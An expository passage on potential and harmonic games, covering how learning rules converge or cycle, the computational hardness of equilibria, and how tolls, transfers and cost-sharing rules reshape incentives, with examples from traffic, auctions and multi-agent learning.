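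Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each of several sizes, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. In the games with a strict pure equilibrium, where any agent that deviates alone earns less, agents started from uniformly random play and repeatedly shifted probability towards strategies that paid more. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no agent could improve its payoff by more than a hundred-millionth. Runs rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 (a harmonic share above about 69 percent) and mostly did when it was above 0.6 (a harmonic share below about 31 percent). Runs from 25 random starting points per game showed the same pattern, but games with similar potentialness differed widely in how often they converged.

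Potentialness fell on average as games grew. This is because, when payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, the expected sum of squares of each part is proportional to how many free numbers it has. The potential part's share of the numbers that affect incentives shrinks in larger games, from 3 of 4 with two agents and two strategies each to 999 of 2,700 with three agents and ten strategies each.

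Games from economics have more structure. Potentialness was very low for the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its own bid and no pure equilibrium exists, and learning did not converge. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for contests in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and learning converged in all of these. First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, so changing what the winner pays affects only the other two parts. When bidders did not know each other's valuations, potentialness rose with the number of possible valuations. In that setting, the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, and learning reached it.

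A priority game shows why potentialness cannot replace a check for equilibrium. Lin and colleagues point out that if a fixed ranking decides ties and each level lowers the payoff by a small amount c, no priority game with a conflict has a pure equilibrium, however small c is. In the smallest game, the two steps that were indifferent now gain c, so all four moves of the loop are improvements. At the eight-vehicle intersection, a tiny c leaves potentialness at about 0.67, above the 0.6 mark. Bichler and colleagues note that learning rules like theirs can settle only at strict pure equilibria, so these rules cannot settle in this game. Potentialness is a useful predictor on average for random games, but no value below 1 guarantees an equilibrium or convergence.

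### Following only the potential part

If the harmonic part makes agents cycle, one might train them on the potential part alone. Zhang and colleagues do this for agents that learn together. At each step, their method combines the agents' policy updates into one vector and replaces it with the corresponding vector from the gradient field that best fits the updates over a region of policies. One version samples policies, links nearby ones in a graph and solves the same least-squares problem as for a finite game. The other trains a neural network to represent the potential. Agents that follow the exact projection with small enough steps cannot cycle, because the fitted potential never decreases.

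The agents can nevertheless stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium of the original game. In case B with a1 = a2 = 1, suppose the method fits a gradient to the incentives over a disc of radius 2 around the origin. A gradient cannot reproduce any of the rotation around the centre of a disc, so the fit keeps the incentives 1 − x1 and 1 − x2 and discards the terms x2 and −x1. The agents then stop at (1, 1), while the equilibrium is (1, 0). At (1, 1), agent 1 could gain 1/2 by raising its number to 2, and agent 2 could gain 1/2 by lowering its number to 0.

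Where the agents stop also depends on the region used for the fit. If the disc is centred on (1, 0), the discarded part is zero there and the agents do stop at the equilibrium. If the method kept refitting over a tiny disc around the agents' current position, it would discard nothing there, and the agents would spiral as before. In the game where one player minimises xy and the other maximises it, fitting over a disc around the origin discards everything, so the players stay wherever they start.

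Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on this error. They define a profile's gap from equilibrium as the largest gain from any change in the agents' policies, as predicted from their incentives at that profile. This gap is at most the gap for the fitted potential plus D·‖R‖, where D is the diameter of the space of policies and R is the discarded part at that profile. With more training the first term shrinks to zero, but the second does not. Even where R is zero, the profile meets only a first-order condition. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so can a profile where an agent could gain by making a large change to its policy.

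Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on Melting Pot, a suite of simulated social situations such as cooking together or keeping a shared river clean. They added it to a standard learning algorithm called MAPPO. Over three representative scenarios, the average normalised return was 89.8 percent for MAPPO alone, 100 percent with the graph version and 95.8 percent with the neural version. These scores measure how much reward the agents collected, not whether they reached an equilibrium. Agents may collect more reward because they ignore part of their own incentives.

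## Learning with and without a potential

In a finite game with a potential, agents who take turns making improving moves must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Real agents often adjust differently. They may respond to others' average past play, gradually shift their probabilities of choosing each action, or all move at once.

### Why learning climbs a potential

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each agent records how often the others have used each strategy and plays a best reply to those frequencies. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that in a finite potential game the frequencies approach equilibrium.

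To see why, let P be the average potential when each agent randomises independently with its own frequencies. Let G be the sum of the gains each agent could make by switching alone to a best reply. Round T+1 moves every agent's frequencies 1/(T+1) of the way towards its best reply. If the agents' moves did not interact, P would rise by G/(T+1). Because they all move at once, the rise can be smaller, but by at most C/(T+1)² for some constant C.

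These shortfalls have a finite sum, and P cannot exceed its maximum, so the terms G/(T+1) must also have a finite sum. But the terms 1/(T+1) add up to infinity, so G cannot stay above any positive level ε. It also cannot keep returning to ε, because frequencies change so slowly that each return would keep G above ε/2 until T had grown by a fixed proportion. Each return would then add a fixed amount to the sum. G therefore shrinks to zero, and the frequencies approach equilibrium.

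The frequencies can settle even if the agents' behaviour does not. Suppose the two drivers who want to be on the same side start on opposite sides, and each changes sides whenever their record of the other is evenly split. They then both switch in every round and are never on the same side. Each driver's frequencies approach one half for each side, which matches an equilibrium in which both drivers choose by tossing a coin.

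Agents who follow their own gradients climb P together if their steps are small, as in the policy gradient method for Markov games. No-regret learning also works. An agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have received by playing the best single strategy in every round, and a learning rule is "no-regret" if the average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the other agents do. In the best-known family of such rules, follow-the-regularised-leader, the agent picks the probabilities in each round that maximise its total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. With one common choice of penalty and very small steps, this becomes the replicator dynamic, which raises the potential until all the strategies each agent uses have the same payoff.

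Without a potential, low regret implies much less. Average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed strategy. Bichler and colleagues point out that agents in such a pattern may always play strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

### How long the climb can take

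Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that some congestion games have starting profiles from which improving moves always take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, even when the strategies are routes through a road network. In a PLS problem, the goal is to find a solution that no small change improves. Nobody knows a fast method for any PLS-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

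In the simplest construction, each agent joins side 0 or side 1, and some groups of three agents have a weight. If all three members of a group pick the same side, each incurs a penalty equal to the group's weight. Any move that lowers an agent's own penalty therefore also lowers the total weight of unanimous groups. Researchers already knew that finding a profile where no single move lowers this total is PLS-complete.

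Such long paths need travel times that span an enormous range. If all travel times are whole minutes, every improving move lowers Rosenthal's function Φ by at least 1. The three drivers began with Φ at 72, and its minimum is 50, so they could make at most 22 moves. With 1,000 drivers, 500 roads and times of at most 60 minutes per road, Φ is at most 30 million, so there can be at most 30 million moves. This limit grows only in proportion to the numbers of drivers and roads.

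An equilibrium is easy to compute if all drivers have the same origin and destination. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel lanes, one for each driver, and let each lane hold one car. The first lane has the delay of the road with one car on it, the second has the delay with two cars, and so on. The routing of n cars with the least total delay in this new network uses each road's fastest lanes first, so it minimizes Φ and is an equilibrium of the original game. Standard methods find it quickly. Approximate equilibria can also be easier to reach. Chien and Sinclair's *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* studies games in which all agents have the same strategies and one more user raises a delay by at most a bounded factor. Agents in these games come close to equilibrium in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of agents and the required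 precision, even when the shortest path to an exact equilibrium is exponentially long.

Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game can be hard even when agents may randomise. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proves that finding any equilibrium, mixed or pure, is as hard as finding, to exponential precision, a point where gradient descent on a smooth function comes to rest. The construction uses groups of five agents with common payoffs, and its strategies are not routes in a network. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extends the result to road networks where the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. Both results concern the worst case, so they do not show that equilibria are hard to find in typical networks.

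### Steps that are too large

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two almost identical learning rules. Both keep a probability for each strategy, shrink it according to the strategy's cost C, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The linear rule multiplies each probability by 1 − εC, and the exponential rule multiplies it by (1 − ε)^C, which equals e^(−LC) for L = −ln(1 − ε).

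They tested the rules on two agents who each choose between two identical roads, where the cost of a road is half the number of its users. Both agents start with the same probability x of choosing road 1, and L is 10. From x = 0.2, the exponential rule moves x to 0.83, then to 0.15, then to 0.85, and x keeps alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855. This happens because each agent shifts toward the road that the other was less likely to use, and both shift at once, so that road becomes the crowded one. From the same start, the linear rule moves x almost exactly to 0.5, an equilibrium, in one round.

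The size of the step causes the cycle. Near x = 0.5, the exponential rule multiplies the agents' distance from 0.5 by 1 − L/4 in each round. At L = 10 this factor is −1.5, so the agents land on the other side of 0.5, 1.5 times as far away. The distance shrinks only if L is below 8.

The cycle also requires the agents to start exactly alike. If agent 1 starts with a higher probability of choosing road 1, the exponential rule widens the gap between their log-odds in every round. Agent 1 ends up on road 1 and agent 2 on road 2, which is a pure equilibrium. In a large population that adjusts all at once, however, a single share describes everyone, so no such gap can arise.

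Palaiopanos and colleagues also found chaos when one road costs 1.4 times as much per user as the other and L is 40. If the agents again start alike, they can then follow a cycle of three rounds. A theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke implies that there are then cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle.

The linear rule converges in every congestion game, for any number of agents and any ε that keeps 1 − εC positive, as long as the rule's rest points are isolated and the agents start with every strategy in use. The proof uses an inequality by Leonard Baum and John Eagon, which applies to any polynomial in the agents' probabilities that has no negative coefficients. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's slope in that probability, then rescaling, raises the polynomial unless the probabilities stay the same. A constant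 minus the average potential can be written as such a polynomial, with slopes 1/ε − C. Multiplying by these slopes and rescaling is the linear rule, so every round that changes the probabilities lowers the average potential.

### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in a game without a potential. In his example, agents 1 and 2 each choose A, B or C. Agent 1 gets 1 for matching agent 2, and agent 2 gets 1 for choosing the letter after agent 1's, with A following C. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each letter with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average.

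Suppose that both start at A. Agent 2 moves to B and stays there until B is the most frequent letter in its record, and agent 1 then follows to B. Agent 2 moves on to C, and the pattern repeats. The longer the game has lasted, the longer it takes to change a record, so in the long run each agent stays with a letter about 2.15 times as long as with the previous one. The frequency of each letter therefore keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent. In every round one of the agents gets 1, so they do better than in equilibrium, where they earn only 2/3 between them.

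In an example by Candogan and colleagues, a tiny change in payoffs starts the same kind of oscillation. Two agents have three strategies each. Both get 1 if they match, and otherwise one gets 1 and the other gets 0. Fictitious play starting from any pure profile settles at a pure equilibrium. If the payoff for matching is slightly less than 1, the frequencies with which the agents play their strategies oscillate forever.

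### Matching pennies and harmonic games

In matching pennies, let d1 and d2 be the agents' probabilities of showing heads minus one half. Agent 1's incentive to raise its probability is 4·d2, and agent 2's is −4·d1. If both continuously follow these incentives, they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

If the agents adjust in rounds, by η times their incentives, they spiral outwards, because each step is tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) calculates that each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.1, the agents need 22 rounds to go from a distance of 0.1 to 0.5, the distance to the nearest edge. With η = 0.01, they need about 2,000. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At the edge, the agents end up in a cycle of best replies.

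The continuous result extends beyond this game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) studied two-agent zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses all strategies. It proved that, from almost every starting point, continuous follow-the-regularised-leader returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Legacci and colleagues proved the same for all harmonic games. Their definition of these games is wider than the one in the previous section, because it gives each strategy a positive weight and requires only that the weighted gains from leaving a profile add up to zero. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) had already proved the result for the replicator dynamic with equal weights.

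The proof combines two facts. The process preserves volume in the space of cumulative payoffs, so a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink. It also keeps one quantity constant, which keeps the agents away from the edge. Under the replicator dynamic, this quantity is the product of all the agents' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. For matching pennies it is x1(1 − x1)·x2(1 − x2), where x1 and x2 are the probabilities of heads. A set that never shrinks and stays within bounds must eventually overlap its earlier positions. The agents' regret stays bounded, so low regret doesn't mean they are getting closer to equilibrium.

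This recurrence breaks down under noise. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) adds random shocks to the continuous process and finds that any noise, however small, makes play in harmonic games drift towards the edge of the strategy space.

### Looking one step ahead

Agents can stop the outward spiral by anticipating each other's moves. In extrapolated learning, they take a trial step, observe the payoffs they would face there, and use those payoffs to update from their original position. The table shows how each method changes the squared distance from equilibrium in matching pennies.

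| Payoffs that the agents use | Squared distance multiplied each round by | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the current profile | 1 + 16η² | 1.16 |
| After a trial step | 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴ | 0.866 |
| At the profile they are about to reach | 1/(1 + 16η²) | 0.862 |

The last method would need knowledge of the future, but agents can approximate it by taking a trial step and observing the payoffs there. Optimistic learning avoids this extra observation by forecasting the next payoffs from those of the last two rounds. Legacci and colleagues proved that both methods converge to equilibrium in every harmonic game if the steps are small enough. In Bichler and colleagues' random games, ordinary learning rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4. But matching pennies is a harmonic game with a potentialness of 0, so a low score is weak evidence of whether agents who look ahead will converge.

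Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that optimistic learning converges at a linear rate in harmonic games, meaning that a bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. The result requires a regularity condition, which always holds if agents interact only in pairs. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the agents reach. Ordinary learning in the pairwise games moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

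The guaranteed speed can be very low. The distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γη²t), where t is the number of rounds and γ depends on the game and the start. The proof requires η to be at most 1/880, so if γ is 1, the bound takes at least 774,400 rounds to shrink by a factor of e. The actual speed may be much higher.

### What no learning rule can do

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no rule in a broad class converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. The rules in this class are uncoupled, meaning that each agent's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. They are also smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and do not depend on past play. Hart and Mas-Colell also require that the equilibrium attract nearby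 profiles at a definite rate.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three agents each choose between two strategies. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In equilibrium, all three choose each strategy with probability 1/2.

A slight change in agent 3's payoffs can shift agent 1's equilibrium probability to any y near 1/2, because agent 1 must keep agent 3 indifferent. The other agents' probabilities stay at 1/2. The rule must come to rest at the new equilibrium, so agent 1's probability must not change there. Agent 1 doesn't know agent 3's payoffs, so its probability must also stay constant at that profile in the original game. Agent 1's speed therefore does not respond to its own probability, and the same is true of the other two agents. These three responses would need a negative sum for the equilibrium to attract nearby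 profiles at a definite rate, but their sum is zero.

The theorem is compatible with convergence in potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in two-agent potential and zero-sum games, because an agent who knows that the game belongs to one of these families can infer something about the other's payoffs. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they also found that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one.

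Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow agents to know all payoffs and assume only that the learning rule is deterministic, continuous and memoryless. Their example is a game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which two agents have three strategies each and the equilibria form a closed ring in the space of strategy profiles.

In their theorem, a process converges if the profiles it can return to, when arbitrarily small errors occasionally disturb it, are exactly the equilibria. No rule achieves this in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. If one did, the process would carry the whole space of profiles continuously into a thin band around the ring. This is impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not.

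Milionis and colleagues conclude in their abstract that some starting points never lead to an equilibrium. If convergence has its ordinary meaning, this claim is stronger than their theorem. Suppose that the agents compute one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, at a speed proportional to what they could still gain by deviating. From every starting point they approach either that equilibrium or another one on the way, even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. But small errors can carry them around the ring, off it, and back to it through profiles that are not equilibria, so the process fails the strict test.

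Milionis and colleagues use this rule to show that games with isolated equilibria, which include almost all games, do have a rule that passes the strict test. The rule requires computing an equilibrium first, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. They conjecture that every rule that passes has this difficulty. They also consider profiles from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. For a set of games that is not vanishingly small, and for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no rule returns to exactly these profiles.

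### Convergence without a potential

Many games without a potential still lead agents to equilibrium. In supermodular games, raising any agent's strategy makes the others want to raise theirs, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose that three agents have the incentives

gi = 1 − xi + 0.4·(the next agent's strategy) + 0.1·(the previous agent's strategy).

Multiplying the cross-effects around the circle gives 0.064 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, so the game has no weighted potential. Because its incentives are linear, it has no generalised ordinal potential either.

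If everyone starts at 0 and all jump to their best replies at once, they go to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the equilibrium at 2. From 4, they go to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Best replies rise with the others' strategies, so agents who start anywhere between 0 and 4 stay between these two sequences and also converge to 2. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that a wide range of learning rules in supermodular games lead agents into the range between the lowest and highest equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it. The three colleagues who choose keyboards also play a supermodular game, but its lowest and highest equilibria are everyone on D and everyone on Q. That range includes every profile, so the colleagues can still cycle.

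Weak cross-effects are enough for convergence, whatever their signs. If m12 = 1/2 and m21 = −1/2, agent 1 pursues agent 2 while agent 2 moves away, but each round of simultaneous best replies halves their distance from equilibrium. In case B the effects are 1 and −1, and the distance stays the same. Smaller steps make case B converge too. If each agent moves by η times its incentive, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − 2η + 2η² each round, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

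Case B converges because its incentives satisfy a condition that J. B. Rosen studied in 1965. The condition is that for any two different profiles x and y, the sum of (gi(x) − gi(y))·(xi − yi) over the agents is negative. In case B the two cross-effects cancel in this sum, leaving only the terms from each agent's own strategy. Rosen's condition implies that there is at most one equilibrium and that agents who adjust continuously along their incentives approach it. The counterpart of this condition made the traffic equilibrium unique when roads slowed each other unequally.

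In two-agent zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, averages converge even if play does not. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play always approach equilibrium in these games. The average strategies of no-regret learners also approach equilibrium.

### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

Rock-paper-scissors fails the three-way test for a potential, so it is a good game in which to look for cycles in human behaviour. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game* (2014), Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins had groups of eight people play games of this type. Each person's payoff at any moment depended on the whole group's choices, and a coloured map on the screen showed which choices currently paid most.

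When people could change their strategies only gradually, the group's mix of strategies moved in clear cycles, whose size, speed and direction matched standard learning models. When they could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds, cycles were weak or absent. Average play was fairly close to equilibrium in all these conditions, so the averages alone would not have revealed the cycles.

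Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, did find cycles when the game was played in separate rounds. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds in randomly drawn pairs. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1 and a win paid a, which was 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 depending on the group. The students chose each action about a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but the groups tended to move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, completing two or three cycles per 100 rounds.

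Under the replicator dynamic, a large population would spiral into the equilibrium if a is above 2, circle it if a is 2, and spiral away if a is below 2. The groups cycled at all five values of a. Small groups whose members choose partly at random never settle exactly at equilibrium, so they can keep cycling even where a large population would settle. Wang and colleagues reproduced the cycles with a simple model in which a student's next choice depends on whether they just won, lost or tied. Winners, for example, tended to repeat their choice.

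## Potential, welfare and the design of incentives

Agents can raise a potential to its maximum and all end up worse off than when they started. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential P is 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Welfare at these profiles is 6, 5 and 2, so each defection raises P and lowers welfare.

### Pigou's two roads

A standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, shows the same conflict in traffic. A large number of drivers travel between two towns. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, and the wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and spends 1 hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, they would still spend 1 hour, but the other half would spend only 1/2 hour, and the average would fall to 3/4 hour.

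The average time is x·x + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Beckmann's function for these roads is x²/2 + (1 − x), which falls until x = 1. Both slopes include the time x that one more driver spends on the narrow road, but the slope of the average time also includes the total delay x that this driver causes the others.

Sandholm shows that the two functions are proportional, and so do not conflict, if 1 percent more traffic raises the delay by the same percentage on every road. Pigou's example does not meet this condition, because 1 percent more traffic raises the delay by 1 percent on the narrow road and not at all on the wide one. If the wide road instead took 2(1 − x) hours, drivers would settle at x = 2/3, which is also where the average time is lowest.

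### Bounding the loss

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Pigou's example has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 4/3.

A potential can limit these ratios if it stays close to total cost. Let Φ be Rosenthal's function, or Beckmann's if there are very many drivers. If the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, Φ always lies between half the total cost and the total cost. The total cost at the equilibrium that minimises Φ is therefore at most twice the value of Φ there. Φ is no higher at this equilibrium than at the optimum, where it is at most the optimal total cost, so the equilibrium's total cost is at most twice the optimal total cost.

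This simple argument overstates the loss, since Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that with such delays and very many drivers, the ratio never exceeds 4/3. The loss can be larger when delays rise steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends 1 hour, while the best split gives an average of about 0.28 hours.

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, used the same comparison for k agents who build a network together and split the cost of each link equally among its users. A link that costs c and has n users adds c·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) to Φ. So Φ is at least the total cost and at most H(k) times that cost, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If the agents start from the cheapest network, each improving move lowers Φ, so they stop at an equilibrium that costs at most H(k) times the optimum.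 For 1,000 agents, H(k) is about 7.5.

No better general bound is possible. Suppose that three agents can share a link that costs 1.01, or use private links that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. When all three share, each pays about 0.337, so the third agent leaves for its private link at 1/3. The other two now pay 0.505 each, so the second leaves for its link at 1/2. The first would then pay 1.01 alone, so it leaves too. In the only equilibrium, all three use their private links, at a total cost of H(3) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83.

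Other equilibria can be much worse than the best one. If k agents choose between two parallel links that cost 1 and k, all of them using the expensive link is an equilibrium, because each pays 1 and would still pay 1 by switching alone to the cheap link. The potential Φ is H(k) when all use the cheap link and k·H(k) when all use the expensive one, so log-linear learning with low noise leads to the cheap link. Anshelevich and colleagues also show that it is NP-hard to tell whether a network has an equilibrium below a given cost. If agents pay in proportion to different weights, the game no longer has this potential, and the price of stability can grow in proportion to k.

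### Charging for harm

A designer can also change the incentives so that the potential becomes welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the other agent's payoff by 3 if the other cooperates and by 4 if the other defects. If the designer charges defectors these amounts, defecting changes their own payoffs by 2 − 3 = −1 and 1 − 4 = −3 respectively, which are exactly the changes in welfare. Both changes are negative, so both agents cooperate.

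Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, applies this idea to large populations. Let xj be the number of people who choose action j, and Fj their payoff. The price of action i is the harm that one more person choosing it does to everybody else at the moment:

price of i = −Σj xj·∂Fj/∂xi.

A person who chooses i then receives Fi + Σj xj·∂Fj/∂xi, which is the slope in xi of the total payoff Σj xj·Fj. Total payoff is therefore a potential for the new game, even if the old game had none.

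On the narrow road, adding drivers raises the travel time of the x drivers there at the rate 1, so the toll is x, measured in the money value of an hour. Travel time plus the toll is now x + x = 2x, and drivers use the road until 2x = 1, which gives the optimal split, x = 1/2. Beckmann's function with the toll included is x² + (1 − x), the average travel time.

The drivers do not gain until the toll revenue is returned to them. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, and the rest spend an hour, so everyone still bears a cost of 1. The whole gain of 1/4 is toll revenue. The planner can share it equally among the drivers without affecting anyone's choice of road, since one driver's toll hardly changes the total, and everyone's cost then falls to 3/4.

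Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* describes a way to balance the budget directly when the number of drivers is fixed. The planner makes the costs of all roads proportional to their marginal social costs instead of equal. In Pigou's example, the right proportion is 3/4. At the optimal split, this means a toll of 1/4 on the narrow road and a subsidy of 1/4 on the wide one, so every driver's total cost is 3/4. If people can also stay at home, the subsidy may attract too many drivers.

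Pigou proposed a fixed charge equal to the harm done at the efficient outcome, so the planner has to know that outcome in advance. Sandholm's prices change with current behaviour. Suppose the wide road has a view that makes its hour feel like 0.8 hours, and the planner does not know this. With a fixed toll of 1/2, 30 percent of drivers choose the narrow road. With the variable toll, drivers choose the narrow road until 2x = 0.8, which gives 40 percent, the new optimum.

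Sandholm proves that people reach the efficient outcome from any starting point if total payoff is concave, so that it has no separate lower peaks. This holds for a broad class of adjustment processes in which people tend to move towards actions with higher payoffs and stop only at equilibria. Delays that rise ever faster with traffic make total payoff concave.

If welfare has several peaks, agents can stop at a lower one. Suppose each of the two hunters receives its own catch plus a payment equal to the other's. Each then gets 6 if both hunt hare, 10 if both hunt stag and 3 if they differ. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, but both hunting stag now has the higher potential. Under log-linear learning at β = 1, both hunt stag 98 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the payments. *Evolutionary Implementation in Aggregative Games* (Lahkar and Mukherjee, 2020) gives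 concavity conditions that rule out lower peaks when payoffs depend on an agent's own action and the total of all actions. Its examples include public goods and the overuse of a common resource.

### Prices and transfers

A charge that depends only on an agent's own action cannot create an exact potential where none exists, because it cancels in every loop sum.

In case B with a1 = a2 = 1, welfare is highest at (1, 1), because the terms x1·x2 and −x1·x2 in the two payoffs cancel. A planner can make (1, 1) the equilibrium by charging agent 1 a price of 1 per unit and paying agent 2 the same price. But agents who take turns jumping to their best replies still cycle around a square, now centred on (1, 1). If agent 1 instead pays agent 2 the amount x1·x2, the incentives become 1 − x1 and 1 − x2, so each agent moves straight to 1 whatever the other does. This transfer needs no money from the planner.

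Sandholm's prices belong with such transfers because they depend on what others do. In the example of the main road and side road with their two bypasses, one more car on the main road delayed the x2 drivers on the side road, but a car on the side road did not delay drivers on the main road. Charging drivers for the delay they cause adds x1 + x2 to the cost of the main road and x2 to that of the side road, which makes the costs 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2. Each road now affects the other at the rate 1, and total travel time is the potential. With traffic treated as a continuous flow, the total falls from 160 minutes to about 135, as most drivers leave the main road. A toll on the main road that depended only on its own traffic would leave the two effects unequal, at 0 and 1.

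In priority games, removing the harmonic part may leave vehicles with no incentive to choose one level over another. Charging each vehicle for the delay it causes others removes the harmonic part entirely, but because the total number of waits is the same at every profile, each vehicle then gets the same payoff whatever level it announces. By contrast, the rewards for place that Lin and colleagues studied leave a harmonic share of at least 1/N when all N agents conflict.

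### Paying agents for a common loss

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes transfers of this kind for coordinating software agents, such as planning programs and code checkers, that work on one task. The designer knows a system loss L, which measures how far the joint result is from the target. Each agent i has a private cost Ci(xi) for its own action and receives the transfer

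ti = −L(x) + hi,

where hi may depend on the others' actions but not on xi. Its payoff ti − Ci(xi) equals minus the global loss, L + ΣCj, plus terms that agent i cannot affect. Minus the global loss is therefore an exact potential, and its only equilibrium is the global optimum.

The proof of that last point requires the optimum to lie inside the range of possible actions, and the global loss to be smooth and strictly convex in all actions jointly. If the loss is not convex, agents can stop at a local minimum. In one of Grassi's simulations, they stopped at a loss 62 percent above that of the best outcome, though 45 percent below the loss without the transfers.

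For example, suppose two agents produce x1 and x2 towards a target of 10, with L = (x1 + x2 − 10)² and costs x1² and x2². The optimum is 10/3 each, with a global loss of 33.3. If the agents split L equally, each produces 2.5 and the global loss is 37.5. With the transfers, each produces the optimal 10/3.

The designer does not need to know the agents' costs to reach this equilibrium, because each agent subtracts its own. But if all agents adjust at once, the designer must announce a safe step size, which requires knowing an upper bound on how sharply their costs curve. In the example, steps must be below 1/3. If the costs were 5x1² and 5x2², steps would have to be below 1/7. As the number of agents N contributing to one total grows, the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so learning takes longer.

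The transfers do not balance the budget. At the optimum, L is 11.1, and if the hi are zero each agent pays all of it, so the designer collects twice the loss. Refunds through the hi cannot correct this at every profile, because the surplus contains the term 2·x1·x2, while agent 1's refund may depend only on x2 and agent 2's only on x1. Grassi also leaves open whether agents would choose to take part.

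Grassi also does not analyse agents that manipulate the adjustment process. Suppose agent 1 stops at 2 and agent 2 then plays its best reply, 4. The loss L rises to 16, but agent 1's own production cost falls to 4, so it bears 20 in total instead of 22.2. The global loss rises to 36. Agent 1 can gain this way because the equilibrium rules out gains only from unilateral deviations, and here agent 2 also changes its action.

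### Rules for sharing costs

Designers often cannot add money and can only choose how to divide an existing cost. Suppose two airlines, one with a large plane and one with a small plane, each choose one of two identical airports. A runway costs 10 if the large plane uses it and 4 if only the small plane does.

| Rule | Large plane: alone, sharing | Small plane: alone, sharing | Collected when they share |
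|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10, 5 | 4, 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 10, 8 | 4, 2 | 10 |
| Marginal contribution | 10, 6 | 4, 0 | 6 |

Under an equal split, the large plane does better sharing an airport and the small one does better alone. The large plane therefore keeps following the small one between the airports. The loop sum is 12, and there is no pure equilibrium. The Shapley value divides the saving from sharing, 14 − 10 = 4, equally between them. Each gains 2 when either joins the other, so the cross-effects match and a potential exists.

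Under the marginal contribution rule, each airline pays what its presence adds to the total cost. Total cost is then the potential, so the cheapest arrangement is always an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. But the airlines' payments fall 4 short of the runway's cost.

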